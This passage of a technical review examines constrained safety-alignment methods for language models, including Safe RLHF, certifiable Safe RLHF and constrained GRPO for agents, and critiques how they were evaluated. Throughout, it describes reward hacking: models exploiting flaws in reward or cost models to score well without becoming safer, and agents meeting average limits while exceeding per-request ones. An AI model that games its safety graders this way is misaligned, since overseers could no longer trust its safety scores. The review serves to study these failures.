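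| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Rectified | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

Safe RLHF's result on Llama3.2-3B is the clearest case of compensation. The threshold was zero and the mean cost was −6.92, yet the cost model classed almost a quarter of the answers as unsafe. (The mean fell so far partly because Peng and colleagues never let the multiplier drop below 1, so training went on reducing the cost after the model had met the threshold.)

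The fourth column is weak evidence on its own because the cost model that graded the answers also supplied the cost signal in training for both Safe RLHF and the rectified method. A model trained this way can learn to score well with the cost model without becoming safer. The last column is based on GPT-4o's scores, mostly on different prompts, and counts an answer as safe if it scored more than 5 out of 10. On Alpaca-7B, SACPO did better than Safe RLHF by this measure but worse by the cost model's. The rectified method came first by both measures, which supports Peng and colleagues' claim. But 28% of its answers on Alpaca-7B and 31% on Llama3.2-3B still counted as unsafe by GPT-4o's scores, even though the method's stated constraint is that every answer must be safe.

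Peng and colleagues' comparison with Safe RLHF involves other differences besides the rectified cost, though they treat it as a test of that cost alone. On Llama3.2-3B, their method used a learning rate 2.5 times that of Safe RLHF and scaled the reward term down to a twentieth. On Alpaca-7B, the Safe RLHF model was the one Dai and colleagues released after their first round. These differences may account for some of the gap.

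### A fixed penalty and a different cost model

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, drop the adjustable multiplier and maximise

E[R] − λ × max(E[C] − d, 0)

where R is the score from the reward model, λ is fixed and d is the threshold. This penalises only the excess over the threshold, like the 200-point penalty that gave the delivery robot its best policy.

Their guarantee has a short proof. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and R_max. The best policy within the threshold incurs no penalty, so the policy that maximises the expression above must score at least as high. It can earn at most R_max more in reward, so its penalty is at most R_max and its excess cost is at most R_max/λ. Setting λ = R_max/ε therefore keeps the excess to at most ε. If rewards go up to 10 and the tolerance is 0.01, λ has to be 1,000. The guarantee does not cover the models that Pandit and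 colleagues trained, because the proof assumes that training finds the exact optimum, and they chose a moderate λ by trial instead of using R_max/ε.

The penalty applies to the mean, as they acknowledge, so by itself it does not stop very safe answers from offsetting unsafe ones. With costs of −10 and +5, the mean is below zero, so the penalty is zero. Their cost model does much more to prevent this, because it scores each answer between 0 (safe) and 1 (unsafe). On that scale, the same two answers would score close to 0 and 1, and their mean of about 0.5 would exceed any sensible threshold. Since no cost is negative, Markov's inequality also applies again, so under a threshold of 0.05, at most 10% of answers can score 0.5 or more.

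Pandit and colleagues changed the cost model for a different reason. A model trained on rankings has to score one of two harmless answers as more harmful than the other. Five answers to one prompt produce ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels and push a safe answer's score above zero. They also found that the Safe RLHF cost model reacted to words more than to meaning. For example, when a reply told a novelist to have the character call a locksmith, the model classed it as unsafe.

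They trained their own cost model on 2,500 answers labelled safe or unsafe, then compared it with the Safe RLHF cost model on 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF model. The new cost model passed 786 answers, and human experts agreed that 714 of those were safe. The Safe RLHF cost model passed only 94 and rejected at least 628 that the experts considered safe. In Peng and colleagues' test, which used different prompts, a Safe RLHF cost model had passed 91% of Safe RLHF's answers. A threshold on a score means little when the score depends this much on the prompts.

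In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, certifiable Safe RLHF beat Safe RLHF in 59% of cases on harmlessness and 54% on helpfulness, counting ties as half. On 120 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request, it gave 106 safe answers and Safe RLHF gave 22. But Pandit and colleagues judged the safety of those answers with the new cost model, which they had also used to train certifiable Safe RLHF. They also changed the cost model and the penalty together, so the comparisons cannot show which change helped.

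### Caution at every token

Neither method gives extra weight to rare and severe harms. *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tries to do so by applying a risk measure at each token. The measure is either CVaR (the mean of the worst fraction of outcomes) or the entropic risk measure, which gives high costs exponentially more weight.

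Measuring risk at every step is stricter than measuring it once. Suppose an answer causes harm only if it takes two unlikely turns in a row, each with a probability of 10%, and harm has a cost of 1. The expected cost is 0.01, and the mean cost of the worst half of answers is 0.02. Averaging over the worst half separately at each turn gives a risk of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 after the first unlikely turn and 0.1 × 0.2/0.5 = 0.04 at the start. Each further unlikely turn required for harm would double the ratio of this measure to the expected cost.

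Zhang and colleagues train the model for helpfulness first and then for safety, while keeping it close to the helpful version. They avoid updating a multiplier during training because estimates of a language model's safety are noisy and can make the updates unstable. In a practical variant, they train the safe version with a large fixed multiplier, then average its weights with those of the helpful version. The designer sets the balance by choosing the proportions of this average, which are not determined by the threshold in the theory.

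On Alpaca-7B, the method achieved a better combination of helpfulness and safety than Safe RLHF and SACPO, as judged by the language model DeepSeek-R1. The safety test had 83 prompts. If a model gave a catastrophic answer once in 1,000 prompts, a test of that size would have only an 8% chance of detecting it, so the test provides little evidence about the rare harms that motivate the method.

A second test measured how well versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct detected the unsafe interactions in a set of 569 multi-turn interactions. The entropic version detected 91% of them, compared with 83% for SACPO and 64% for the original model. The CVaR version detected 81% but raised fewer false alarms, correctly clearing 49% of the safe interactions, compared with 31% for the entropic version and 23% for SACPO. The test did not measure how safely the models act.

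### Thresholds on the reward

Thresholds can also limit a reward once it stops being useful. A reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how too much training against it keeps raising the proxy's score while the true quality of the answers falls. Researchers study this over-optimisation with a "gold" reward model, usually much larger than the proxy, which stands in for human judges. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives the general explanation that strong optimisation leads models to systematically exploit small flaws in a proxy.

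In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) study systems that combine several reward models, each scoring a different aspect of quality. They set a threshold for each model at the point where its score stops being a good guide to quality. The Lagrange multipliers act as weights on the reward models and change during training to keep each score within its useful range.

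Somebody has to find those points. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes one way, in its own version of the method with a single reward model:

1. Train several models to maximise the proxy, without a KL penalty.
2. Plot the gold model's score against the proxy's score, and find where the gold score stops improving.
3. Take the most cautious of these points as the threshold.
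4. Train a new model to reach that proxy score while staying as close as possible to the original model.

If the gold score peaks when the proxy reaches 6, for example, the designer should train the new model to reach 6 rather than 9. Moskovitz and colleagues also developed a method that searches for these proxy scores during a single training run. Both approaches require a measure of quality that is more reliable than the proxy, and if that measure were easy to obtain, the designer would use it as the reward.

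Cost models are proxies too, so the same problem can affect safety. The rectified method reduced Alpaca-7B's mean cost to −13.85, well within the range that the cost model classifies as safe, but GPT-4o still flagged more than a quarter of the answers. Lowering the threshold on the same cost model might only have produced answers that exploit the model's mistakes.

### Agents that use tools

Dai and colleagues designed Safe RLHF for single answers. An agent that uses tools takes many steps, and an early mistake can do harm before the agent gives its final answer. In 2026, researchers began applying thresholds to such agents, often with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several attempts at the same task and scores each relative to the others.

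GRPO divides each attempt's score by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which causes a problem for multipliers. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis and de Schaetzen, 2026) shows that if a designer adds up the reward and the weighted costs before this division, changing one multiplier also changes the influence of everything else. Suppose the reward and two costs vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, and both multipliers are 1. The combined score has a standard deviation of √3, so each part has a weight of 0.58. If the first multiplier rises to 10, the standard deviation rises to about 10.1, and the weights of the reward and the second cost both fall to 0.10. If the multiplier rose because an agent breached its privacy limit, the agent would then learn less from its other errors. The solution is to divide each signal by its own standard deviation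 before combining them. Girgis and de Schaetzen report that constraints held better this way in a grid world, a driving benchmark and a mathematical reasoning task, without any loss of performance.

*GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) also uses the method, to train agents that choose clinical actions for simulated patients, with separate costs for safety and for diagnostic spending. It notes that the method does not guarantee that an agent meets the safety constraint, so it reports the measured level of safety. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses a similar objective to train models that control robots from images and instructions, inside a learned simulation of the world.

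*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) argues that an expected cost does not show whether an agent stayed within budget on each request. If users allow ten tool calls per request, an agent that makes two calls on half of the requests and 18 on the rest averages ten, so it meets a limit on the mean but exceeds the users' limit on half of the requests.

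Some developers train agents without thresholds. *RUBAS* (2026) grades an agent's whole run on its choice of tools, the inputs it gives them, its final response and its helpfulness, and uses the grades as rewards. *RUBAS* reports that this improved safety on several benchmarks while the agents remained useful. The grades give more detailed feedback than a single safe-or-unsafe verdict, but the method doesn't let an operator set a limit, such as dangerous tool calls on at most 1% of runs.

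### Evidence on larger models

The experiments described above on Safe RLHF and its successors used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still takes its costs from a 7-billion-parameter model from the original Safe RLHF project.

One likely reason is the amount of computation required. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF takes a lot of memory and computation because it has to train a reward model, a cost model and the language model itself. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) avoids retraining the language model by balancing reward against cost when the model generates an answer.

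Results on small models could overstate or understate how well a threshold works on larger ones. Larger reward models and more training data reduced over-optimisation in the gold-model experiments, so a larger cost model might make the threshold more meaningful. But a more capable language model may also be better at finding answers that the cost model wrongly scores as safe.
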